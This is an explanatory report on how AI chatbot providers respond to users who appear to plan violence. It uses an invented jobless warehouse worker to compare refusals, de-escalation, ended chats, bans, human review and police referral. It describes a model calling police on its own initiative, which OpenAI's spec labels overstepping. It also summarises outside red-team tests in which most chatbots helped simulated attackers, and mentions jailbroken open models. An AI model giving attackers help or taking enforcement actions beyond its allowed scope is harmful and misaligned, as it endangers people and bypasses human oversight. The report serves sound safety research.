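# Graduated responses to suspected violent plots in AI conversations

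## Who can act on a suspected plot, and what each response does

When a company that runs an AI chatbot finds a conversation in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone, it can respond in several ways, from having the chatbot decline a question to calling the police. The responses differ in who makes the decision, who finds out about it, and how much harm a wrong guess does. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell from the figure whether reporting is rising or what share of worrying conversations lead to a report.

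An invented case helps keep the people and the decisions distinct. Martin has lost his warehouse job. On Monday he asks a chatbot to help him write a complaint about the supervisor who dismissed him. On Tuesday night he asks whether the complaint could get her fired, and adds that she'll get what's coming to her either way. On Thursday he asks how long the police took to arrive at several past workplace shootings, and says it's for a story. On Saturday he asks how people get through a staff entrance without a badge, and mentions that Monday will be the last shift she ever runs.

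The messages here are worrying as a sequence, though no single one proves much. People write worse about their bosses every day, and crime writers do need police response times. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) likewise says that a message can look harmless alone while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something more serious.

Martin is the user. The model is the AI system that answers him, and it has little information beyond what he types. The provider is the company that runs the model and holds his account and conversations. Its trust-and-safety staff, the employees or contractors who investigate misuse and enforce the usage rules, can compare Monday's messages with Saturday's and look for other accounts he may have. Of these, only the police can visit his home, find out whether he owns a gun and speak to the supervisor, but they won't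 know about any of this unless someone tells them.

### The responses, from mildest to most severe

| Response | Who acts | Who learns of the suspicion | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: the model declines to give the help requested | The model | The user | Very easy: he rephrases or looks elsewhere |
| Support and de-escalation: the model addresses the anger and suggests people who can help | The model | The user | Very easy: he ignores the advice |
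| Warning that the conversation breaks the rules | The model or the provider | The user | Easy, though he may write less freely afterwards |
| Ending the chat | The model or the provider | The user | Easy, if he can open another |
| Suspension or ban | The provider | The user and the staff on the case | Possible on appeal; he has no access meanwhile |
| Alerting someone close to the user | The provider | A parent or another contact | Hard: the contact cannot unlearn it |
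| Human review: a trained person reads the conversation and decides what to do | Trust-and-safety staff | The reviewers | Partly: they can drop the case, but a stranger has read it |
| Referral: the provider reports the user to the police on its own initiative | The provider | The police, and anyone they question | Very hard once officers have acted |

Refusal and support work inside the conversation and take effect at once. If the model refuses to answer Martin's question about the staff entrance, it withholds only its own help, and he can still use a search engine. Support addresses Martin himself. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a user writes only that they want to shoot someone. The preferred reply suggests talking to a trusted person or seeking professional support. The *Model Spec* marks a bare "I can't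 help with that" as a minor fault.

The provider starts to enforce its rules when it warns users, ends chats or bans accounts. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, a user who breaks the rules may lose access or face other penalties. Rijo reports that the company can also end chats in which a user fixates on violence. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal, so a wrongful ban can in principle be reversed, but losing the account may disrupt their work in the meantime.

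An alert to a relative is the first response that takes the suspicion outside the company. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when its systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, but it does not let them read the conversation. In April 2026 the company announced a similar feature for adults, who would choose their own contact. OpenAI describes both features as help for a struggling user. Neither fits Martin's case very well, because the person in danger may be his supervisor.

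For Martin, human review is an intrusion. The provider also uses it to decide whether harsher responses are needed, so it often happens earlier than its place in the table suggests. Review starts with a flag, an automated signal that a conversation or account may need review. At OpenAI, trained staff then read the flagged material in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case up for a deeper investigation. Referral is the last step, a practice OpenAI described publicly in August 2025. The company's stated test is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

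### Two kinds of mistake, two thresholds

A false positive is a harmless user who is treated as dangerous at a given stage. Suppose Martin really is writing a story. If software flags him on Saturday, and a reviewer reads the whole week's conversations and drops the case, he is a false positive for the software but not for the reviewer, and the police are never told about him.

A miss occurs when a stage lets a dangerous user through, such as when the software doesn't flag him or the reviewer dismisses the flag. This happened before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, when OpenAI did not alert the police to the attacker's account. An early miss is more serious than it looks because a careful reviewer can clear a harmless user who was flagged by mistake but has no chance to catch a dangerous user who was never flagged.

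The provider controls the balance between these mistakes with two thresholds. The detection threshold is how much suspicion it takes to send a conversation to a reviewer, and the reporting threshold is how much evidence it takes to make a referral. Lowering either one catches more dangerous people, but also more harmless ones. The thresholds can differ. A provider could send Martin's conversation to a reviewer because of Tuesday's remark alone, but require much more evidence before referring him to anyone. This approach relies on reviewers to tell whether he is dangerous or just angry.

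A milder response needs less certainty because it does less harm if the suspicion is wrong. Suppose the staff put the chance that Martin is serious at one in a hundred (an invented figure). Declining to explain how to get past a staff door then seems easy to defend, because if he is harmless he loses only a paragraph of his story. Sending officers to people's homes on the same level of suspicion means frightening ninety-nine harmless people for each dangerous one, and some of those visits will go badly. A provider can also reasonably report a possible mass shooting on thinner evidence than a possible punch, because staying silent could allow much greater harm. So no single level of certainty fits every referral, and anyone who proposes one is also judging how bad an unnecessary police visit is.

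### Why the model does not call the police itself

A model with access to email or a telephone line could technically contact the police on its own. OpenAI ruled this out in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, in a section headed "No other objectives". The section bars models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. A note beside the rule adds that OpenAI monitors for violations and, after human review, may refer cases of imminent and serious physical danger to law enforcement.

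It held to this even where the user would probably welcome the call. In another example from the same document, a frightened user reports that someone is lingering outside their home at night and will not leave. The approved reply tells the user to call the emergency services, while a reply in which the model says it is contacting the police is labelled "Overstepping". That user is the potential victim, so the example does not cover Martin directly. But if the model may not call the police even to protect a frightened user, it presumably may not report an angry one to them either.

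The ban on enforcement can conflict with another instruction in the 2025 edition, that models should "proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm". OpenAI gave both instructions its top rank, called root, and said that when two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. In Martin's case, the model would not make a call, though it could still refuse him and urge him to talk to someone.

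OpenAI has since rewritten the document, reorganizing the guidance around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command, which ranks whose instructions prevail, "fundamentally unchanged". Two additions are consistent with the old ban. OpenAI now warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, and tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. The 2025 position therefore seems likely to survive in substance, but the particular sentence on whistleblowing may no longer be there.

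One change goes the other way, at least on paper. In 2025, the rule that models should limit side effects and prefer reversible actions was at root level, so users could not override it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has since moved it to user level. This probably matters little for police reports, because few users will tell a model to report them.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for the values and behavior of its Claude models, and Anthropic uses the text in training. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI sets rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. OpenAI's ban is therefore evidence only of OpenAI's position, not of what Anthropic wants Claude to do about outside authorities.

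OpenAI gives its general reason for the restriction in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This worry is serious for politics or religion but weaker for murder, which almost everyone agrees is wrong. In Martin's case, the better reasons for the restriction are practical.

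OpenAI concedes that automated systems can pick up worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance", and gives this as a reason for having people review the flags. The model may also not have the full conversation. OpenAI explains in the 2025 Spec that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to process, the system cuts it down, favoring the newest and most relevant material. By Saturday, the model might have the question about the door but not the complaint letter that explains who "she" is.

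People can also deceive a model. Nobody has checked that the person typing is Martin, so someone who dislikes him and finds his laptop open could write a week of threats in his name. Swatting, the practice of making a false emergency report so that armed police go to a victim's home, already works by telephone. A model that called the police on its own would give hoaxers a second route, one that doesn't reveal their voices. Third parties can deceive the model too. OpenAI warns in the Spec of malicious instructions hidden in web pages for the model to follow.

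A model can't investigate a suspected plot, for example by calling a warehouse to check whether the supervisor a user mentioned exists. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec also says a model should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Human reviewers can look at behavior over time and, in difficult cases, consult mental health and behavioral experts. Their review lowers the risk of a baseless report but doesn't remove it, because they can't investigate in person either, and a week of well-forged messages could fool them too.

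The drawback of waiting for human review is the delay. Say the software flags Martin late on Saturday, the case waits in a queue, and a reviewer opens it at nine on Monday, three hours after the supervisor's shift began. OpenAI itself writes of "how quickly violent intent can move from words to action", and if the model's suspicion was right, the review used up time in which the police could have acted. Refusing to help Martin in the chat takes effect immediately, but it doesn't stop him if he already has what he needs.

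If providers called the police automatically, without a human reviewer, police dispatchers would have to sort the reports instead. They would face many more reports and know less about each, so some of the time saved would be lost. Providers can also shorten the wait for human review by handling urgent flags first and staffing weekends. OpenAI gives no figure for review time in its April statement, so outsiders can't tell how often the delay could matter. An automatic call might save a life when the threat is real, the notice is short and the review queue is slow. In those cases, the argument against automatic calls rests on how often models would be wrong, which can change as models improve.

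Providers can also save time by not requiring a complete plan before they act. OpenAI describes its referral criteria as flexible, because a user may never state the target, means and timing. A reviewer who sees Martin's line about the last shift on Saturday night does not have to wait for him to mention a weapon.

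## Refusing, limiting information and talking the person down

On Saturday Martin asks how people get through a staff entrance without a badge. The model can decline, or it can explain in general terms why warehouses use badges and leave out anything that would help him get in. It can also bring up his remark about Monday, ask what he meant, try to calm him down, or give him the number of a crisis line. A good reply probably combines several of these.

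OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully help someone commit violence. It also wants them to answer people who ask about violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving out the details a person would need to carry out an attack. For example, the model could answer Martin's question on Thursday about police response times by saying that they vary widely and that the wait feels endless to the people inside. That is enough for most stories, and it avoids giving him the number of minutes for each shooting.

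### Refusing without ending the conversation

A bare refusal of the Saturday question would be "I can't help with that." The model could instead withhold the same information but engage with Martin. It might write that it won't explain how to get past the door, because he said Monday would be his supervisor's last shift and it sounds as if he may be thinking of hurting her. It could ask whether he is, and whether there is someone he could spend the evening with. It could acknowledge that losing a job is miserable without agreeing that the supervisor deserves any harm, then give him a crisis line and urge him to call the emergency services if he thinks he might act.

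Naming the concern gives a harmless user something to respond to. If Martin meant that the supervisor is retiring on Monday, he can explain that. Asking about intent is trickier, because the model can't check the answer, and OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told models not to use such questions to decide whether to refuse. Asking still makes sense if the model will withhold the information whatever he replies, because the purpose is then to get him talking.

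Sympathy can also do harm if the model endorses the user's grievance. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, interviewed Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. Rice's team tested 11 chatbots with Elevate, a standard set of test conversations about radicalization. In some of them the user looks for information, and the model should notice the risk and withhold some of it. In others the user airs a grievance, and the model should avoid inflaming it. Martin does both in one week, so a model could refuse his question about the door on Saturday and still have done harm on Monday by agreeing that the supervisor had ruined his life.

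It is hard to say where venting stops and risk begins. Rice told Jankowicz that the people judging the Elevate conversations disagreed about this, so a majority of judges was enough to fail a model on a conversation. If people who can read the whole exchange at leisure don't agree, some users will reasonably find any model's reply too suspicious, and others will find the same reply too relaxed.

The right service to suggest is also less obvious than for a suicidal user. According to OpenAI's April statement, ChatGPT shows local helplines to people in distress or at risk of harming themselves, encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. A suicide line is a slightly odd thing to offer a man who is furious with someone else, though a counselor there could at least talk to him. A violence-prevention service would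 suit Martin better if his area has one.

### Carrying warning signs from one chat to the next

On its own, the question about the badge could come from an employee who left his at home. Tuesday's threat makes that much less likely, but the model can't take the threat into account if Martin opens a new chat every day and Saturday's chat doesn't include it.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier remarks that bear on a serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. ChatGPT uses a note in a later conversation only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time but doesn't say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much past context to include and how long to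 take it into account.

In Martin's case, a note might record that he made a threatening remark about a former supervisor on Tuesday and asked about workplace shootings on Thursday. Given that note, the model has good reason to refuse the question about the door and try to calm him down.

The notes are narrow on purpose, which limits how much OpenAI keeps about people's private conversations. But a narrow note could record the threat and leave out the ordinary material around it, such as the complaint letter showing that Martin was trying to settle the matter through official channels. A mistake in a note could also carry over into his later chats. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for users to see or correct the notes.

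OpenAI tested the changes on conversations it had designed to imitate high-risk situations, counting how often the model gave the intended safe response. When the signs of risk were in separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, increased by 52% for danger to other people and 39% for danger to the user. Within one long conversation, safe responses increased by 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm.

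The 52% is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give a starting rate. If the figure is a relative gain, a model that began with safe replies in 20% of cases would have reached about 30% and would still fail most of the time, while one that began at 60% would have reached about 91%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the starting rate can't have been above 48%. On either reading, the model must have been giving the wrong reply in at least a third of these cases before the change, or a gain that large would have been impossible. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in everyday use may have been much lower.

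OpenAI also graded the notes, in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that most notes contained a trivial slip, or that five in six were perfect and one in six was badly wrong, which would be much worse for the people those notes describe. OpenAI published no breakdown of the scores and doesn't say whether people or models did the grading.

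To check for side effects, OpenAI compared everyday chats with and without the summaries and found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred. But this comparison provides little evidence about crime writers or people who have received threats, the harmless users whom the summaries are most likely to affect.

An outside test from the same year is a reason not to read too much into the gains. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), campaigners posing as children in distress judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies harmful, even without trying to get around its safeguards. The test, published in November, covered self-harm and related subjects, so it doesn't measure how ChatGPT handles violence towards others. But self-harm was one of the areas OpenAI said it had improved in May.

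### The limits OpenAI announced in October 2026

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even where the detail is available elsewhere online. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack, including the weapons used and how the attacker got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. People can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning signs.

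These limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so the model doesn't have to guess whether Martin is really writing a story. His question on Thursday would probably get a less detailed answer than before, and a historian would get the same answer. Since the details are public, OpenAI can't keep them from a determined person. The more plausible benefit is that ChatGPT stops helping someone who is becoming absorbed in past attackers to research them.

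Under another of the October changes, ChatGPT will answer more conservatively about anything that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence. Martin's remark on Tuesday might trigger this, but nobody outside the company can tell, because OpenAI has not defined the signs, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out. The company is working to apply the same stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. It is also reducing the practical information teenagers can get about weapons and security systems.

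OpenAI said the changes would start rolling out within a few weeks but gave no dates for individual changes. It has published no figures on how well they work.

### What happened when outsiders tested the chatbots

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to run the most direct test of how chatbots respond to a user who seems to be planning an attack. Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios were set in the United States and Europe and included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings. Android Authority reports that the supposed users seemed distressed and moved towards violence gradually, and that the researchers included clues to their motives that a chatbot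 could have noticed.

Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped the user more often than not. About 75% of all replies gave him some help, and only 12% discouraged him. Perplexity helped in every reply and Meta AI in 97%, while Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time. Claude was also the only one that consistently tried to talk the user out of violence. It did so in 76% of its replies, often including a crisis helpline with the refusal.

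Gizmodo reports a total of 720 replies and questions the scope and statistical rigor of the exercise. If the researchers divided the replies evenly, each chatbot gave 72. The gap between Perplexity and Meta AI is then two replies, which is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between Claude and the rest is too large to dismiss. On the same assumption, the other nine chatbots together discouraged the user in roughly one reply in twenty, so My AI, which mostly refused, must usually have refused without trying to change the user's mind.

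Expressing concern does little good if the model then helps. In one of the tests, Microsoft's Copilot began its reply with a remark about needing to be careful and then gave detailed advice about weapons.

Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, wrote that the requests should have met with "an immediate and total refusal". That is surely right for the most explicit ones. But every user in the test was a would-be attacker, so a chatbot that refused to discuss violence with anyone would have got a perfect score for refusing. The test can't measure how many novelists and worried parents a stricter chatbot would turn away.

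The results are also a year old. Google and OpenAI responded that their newer models have better safety features, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Several groups have tested chatbots since then, though on somewhat different tasks.

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, put the same request to four chatbots in May and June 2026. Google's Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, ChatGPT fell in between, and Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it started. Meta's chatbot had previously helped in 97% of replies, so Meta may well have changed something. But the audit covered online harms in general, and the two results come from different questions.

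Newer models aren't always safer. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent models would argue for extremist positions on request. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never did, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost always did, and the researchers judged that Gemini had got worse.

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, ran a much larger test focused on help with terrorism, using hundreds of prompts and more than 130 AI systems. Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, reports that 60% of the systems failed. In an earlier run with 27 leading models, about a third of the replies gave a would-be attacker usable help. The first figure counts systems and the second counts replies, and a system can fail overall while answering most questions safely, so the difference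 isn't evidence that chatbots got worse between the runs. In November, ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) described a similar exercise by the US Government Accountability Office with Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.

None of these groups repeated CCDH's scenarios on the newer models, so they can't confirm or refute what Google and OpenAI said about those models. Chatbots still failed tests by outside groups in late 2026, and the differences between companies remained large.

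The earlier Tech Against Terrorism test used single questions, so it didn't capture the gradual build-up in a week like Martin's. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) studied longer conversations in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*. They gave ten chatbots prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and scored the risk in about 1,800 replies from one to five. For mainstream chatbots, the average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, which is still low.

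The replies also didn't become meaningfully more careful as the prompts moved closer to real-world action. Once a chatbot had settled into a way of replying, it tended to keep it. A model that is agreeable about Martin's grievance on Monday and Tuesday may therefore still be agreeable when it should stop. Claude was again the only model that consistently de-escalated.

### What refusing can't do

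If the model refuses to help Martin on Saturday and the provider's software doesn't flag the conversation for staff, his supervisor goes to work on Monday without knowing about the conversation.

Martin can also take the question elsewhere. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* reports that open models, which anyone can download, complied with almost every request after someone had removed their safety controls. Dukić and colleagues found something similar in Arya, an online chatbot from Gab.ai, which gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180. One careful provider can deny Martin its own help and delay him, which may matter if he is acting on impulse. But if he moves to a model running on his own computer, no trust-and-safety staff will see what he writes next. This is a practical reason to refuse in a way that keeps him in the conversation.

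Refusing too much can also harm people. Suppose the supervisor opens a chat instead of Martin. She writes that a man she dismissed has said she'll get what's coming to her, and asks whether somebody could get in through the staff entrance without a badge. Her question is almost the same as Martin's, and her messages also contain a threat, a workplace and a way in. A bare refusal would be useless to her. A good reply would tell her to report the threat to the police and her employer, and to have the company cancel his badge and check the door, none of which would help an attacker. A model that becomes more guarded at the first mention of violence has to tell her apart from Martin, and OpenAI's published figures don't include a test of that.

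### Whether talking to someone makes violence less likely

Dukić and colleagues want providers to build responses that go beyond refusing, ending the conversation or blocking the account. They suggest de-escalation and referral to support for people who are well short of an imminent attack. They propose exploring these responses with prevention specialists and having them independently evaluated, and do not present them as proven.

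That caution is justified. OpenAI, CCDH and Dukić and colleagues all measured chatbots' replies to invented users, who had no real intention of hurting anyone for a good reply to weaken. Their results show that some models reliably write calming replies, but provide no evidence that those replies would calm a real person in Martin's state of mind. Some people might find the same words patronizing and leave angrier.

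Attacks are so rare that even a provider with hundreds of millions of users would struggle to show that one style of reply led to fewer of them. It would also be hard to defend an experiment that gave some apparently dangerous people the worse reply. A provider could more easily measure whether users drop the subject after an engaging refusal, whether they open the link to a helpline, and whether they come back the next day with the same plan. These don't directly measure whether violence was prevented, and a user who drops the subject may only have become more guarded.

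An engaging refusal is still the better choice, because it withholds as much as a bare one and costs the provider almost nothing extra. But if staff later see Martin's conversation, they shouldn't mark him as a lower risk just because the model handled him well. His own replies are better evidence. If he says he was drunk and ashamed and has already phoned his brother, that is some evidence of lower risk, though he could be lying.

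## Ending chats, warning users and suspending accounts

By Saturday night the model has declined to explain the staff entrance and has asked Martin what he meant about Monday. He ignores the question and asks about the entrance again. The model can keep refusing or end the chat. If he continues in other chats, the provider can suspend his account for a day or permanently. These are all forms of disengagement, in which the model or the provider stops serving the user. A warning may come before or with any of them.

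In April OpenAI wrote that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, happens directly between the company and the user. This spares harmless users from having their relatives alerted or police sent to their home, but it also means that the supervisor isn't told.

### Ending the chat

In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end conversations in its consumer chat apps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Claude may do this only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort when a user persists with harmful or abusive requests after several attempts to redirect them. The user then can't send any more messages in that chat, but can immediately open a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

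Anthropic built the feature mainly for Claude's benefit. In tests before release, Opus 4 showed what the company called apparent distress when users pressed it for harmful content. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but thought letting it end chats was an easy precaution. It instructed Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. If Martin seems ready to act on Monday, Claude should stay and keep trying. Anthropic called the feature an ongoing experiment, so it may have changed the instruction for later models. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes failed attempts to make Claude end a chat, which is unsurprising because the feature is meant for extreme cases.

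OpenAI's October 2026 plan is based on the danger to other people. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats automatically when a user of any age appears to be fixating on violence. Constantin adds that this includes fixating on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account if several chats end this way. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the company is working with mental health and violence prevention experts on automated ways to intervene earlier. Neither Constantin nor Bot Mutiny reports what the user will see when a chat ends, or any exception for people who seem about to act.

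So ChatGPT might end Martin's chat at the point where Anthropic told Claude to stay. The companies disagree about how to respond when someone's fixation on violence has turned into a plan, which is when a mistake would do the most harm. Their designs conflict less over fixation alone, which is different from imminent danger. Someone who discusses past attackers with a chatbot every night for months is fixated on violence but may have no plan, and OpenAI wants to step in at that stage.

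There is a decent case for ending the chat. Doing so breaks the pattern that Dukić and colleagues found, in which a chatbot keeps replying as it did early in the conversation. If Martin opens another chat, he starts with a model that hasn't yet sided with him. Ending the chat also sets a firmer limit than a fifth refusal would. For the user who spends every evening talking about past attackers, the conversation may strengthen the fixation even when each reply is careful.

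But once the chat ends, Martin gets no more suggestions that he phone a helpline or his brother. He also can't explain that the supervisor is retiring on Monday, or let slip that he has bought a gun. Either would help a reviewer a great deal, provided someone is reading what he writes. A man who has just lost his job may also take the ended chat as one more rejection. Neither company's announcement of its feature gave evidence of how angry people react to an ended chat.

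For someone who seems about to act, Anthropic's rule is better. The model can withhold everything useful without ending the chat, so ending it adds little to the supervisor's safety and gives up a chance to change the user's mind. When a user is fixated but shows no sign of a plan, the choice is closer, and ending the chat may well be right. But the software has to tell these users apart, and it will sometimes flag a crime novelist, or someone frightened by their own unwanted thoughts of hurting a person they love. Ending the chat would be a bad way to respond to that frightened person, who is asking for reassurance.

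Ending a chat doesn't keep a user out for long, because they can start another, so what happens next matters more. If one of OpenAI's safety summaries carried Tuesday's threat into the new chat, Martin would start fresh with a model that had a record of the threat, which is arguably better than continuing the old chat or starting a blank one. And if software has flagged a user as fixated on seriously harming someone, it would be odd for no human to look at the conversation. The published accounts of the October plan don't mention whether ending a chat creates a summary or sends the chat to a reviewer.

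### Warning the user

OpenAI's most detailed public example of a warning concerns child sexual abuse material rather than violent plots. On 16 November 2026 it announced warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find such material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes the sequence. The warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and points the person towards help. OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, and eventually the company may close the account or report the user to the authorities.

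OpenAI is quicker to pause accounts over abuse images than it plans to be over violence, where it has mentioned a pause only after ending several of a user's chats. The difference makes sense because people have many innocent reasons to discuss murder and very few to look for abuse images.

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes these measures as interrupting harmful behavior and pointing people towards help. The company consulted Protect Children, a Finnish organization; the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that runs the Stop It Now helpline; and two academics, Caoilte Ó Ciardha and Joel Scanlan. Newsroom America mentions an independent evaluation of a trial of deterrent messages, without giving results. But Scanlan and his colleagues have tested warnings elsewhere for years, and their experiments are some of the best evidence available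 on whether short on-screen messages can stop people.

### The honeypot experiments

Much of this work comes from a group around Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania. The group used honeypots, fake websites that serve as bait. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of program evaluations, the researchers built a working bodybuilding site called GetFit and advertised it on social media to young Australian men. They placed fake advertisements for pornography among its articles on diet and muscle. Men who clicked on one were randomly assigned to go straight to the supposed site's entrance page or to see a full-screen warning first. The researchers then counted how many clicked "enter", which led only to a message that the site was down for maintenance.

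The men didn't know they were in a study, so they had no reason to behave well for the researchers. In two of the experiments the bait was "barely legal" pornography, which shows adults who look younger. In the other it was free pornography for men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The researchers never used real abuse material, for legal and ethical reasons.

| Experiment | Men | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
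|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, "barely legal" pornography | 419 | 73% | 48% to 62%, depending on the message |
| 2022, pornography in exchange for an image | 528 | 60% | 43% (text), 38% (text and animation) |
| 2024, "barely legal" pornography | 474 | About 75% | 35% to 47%, depending on the message |

*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) compared four messages. Two concerned harm, either to the viewer or to the women shown, and two concerned the law. The legal messages worked best. Without a warning, 27% of the men turned back. With a warning that viewing the material might be illegal and lead to arrest, about 52% did, so the odds of turning back were roughly three times as high (odds ratio 2.99). A warning that police can trace internet addresses was nearly as effective (odds ratio 2.64).

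The next experiment, in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), used a message saying that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Australia's online safety regulator endorsed the message. Some men also saw a nine-second animation of a man uploading an image and then getting arrested, which seems to have added a little to the message's effect.

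Warnings can also work by offering help instead of frightening people. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) compared a deterrent message with two therapeutic messages that encouraged men to consider getting help. The deterrent message had an odds ratio of 5.02 for turning men back, and the therapeutic messages had odds ratios of 4.06 and 3.05. Pictures didn't make the warnings more effective.

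CrimeSolutions reviewed the two earlier trials and gave the warnings its top rating, "Effective". However, men who got a warning had to clear an extra screen before they reached the entrance page, and some may have left because of the extra step rather than the message. In the 2021 experiment, 38% of men turned back after seeing even the weakest message, against 27% of those who saw no message. Unless the weakest message encouraged some men to continue, the extra screen can explain at most about 11 points of the arrest warning's 25-point effect, and most of the effect seems to come from what the men read.

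The larger limit is that the researchers observed only one website, so a man who clicked "exit" counted as deterred even if he found similar pictures on another site five minutes later.

### Warnings in real use

Field studies have far more users but weaker comparisons. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, studied the British version of Pornhub, which from February 2021 showed a warning to anyone whose search terms suggested an interest in child abuse material. In March 2022 the site added a simple chatbot with prewritten replies that pointed people to Stop It Now. Over the whole project the site showed the warning at least 4.4 million times. The researchers found a statistically significant decline in searches for abuse material, but they had no data from before the warning, so they couldn't compare the site with and without it.

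*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same project, reports that 82% of users who got the warning did not search for such material again in that session. However, some of them would have stopped after one search anyway, and nobody knows how many.

Umbach and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, made a better comparison. Google has shown a message above the results of searches for abuse material since 2013. The old message mostly told people how to report illegal material. In February 2025, Google replaced it in eleven regions with one about the consequences of seeking such material and where to get help. The researchers used search logs to compare the change in people's searches in those regions with the change elsewhere over the same months. The new message cut further searches for abuse material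 in the same session by 3.8 percentage points. This is the gain from replacing an older warning with a better one, so we can learn little from it about the effect of showing any warning rather than none.

Few people took up the offer of help. On Google, 0.73% clicked on a link to it. On Pornhub, the chatbot led to 490 recorded visits to the Stop It Now website, about one for every 5,000 times the chatbot appeared, and 68 calls or chats with the helpline.

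Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, ran an experiment on Ahmia, a search engine for the anonymous Tor network. Over 140 days, more than 3 million searches triggered a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help program. In a randomized comparison, every substantive message got more clicks than a neutral one, and messages about harm got the most. Across the site, the share of warnings that led to a click rose from 8.73% before the campaign to 15.67% during it.

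Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) surveyed more than 6,000 people who were seeking abuse material. Three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behavior or changed it. This is limited evidence that warnings work, because the figure includes people who only reflected, and the respondents were still searching when they answered. The organization also advises sites to keep rotating their warnings, because people stop noticing familiar ones.

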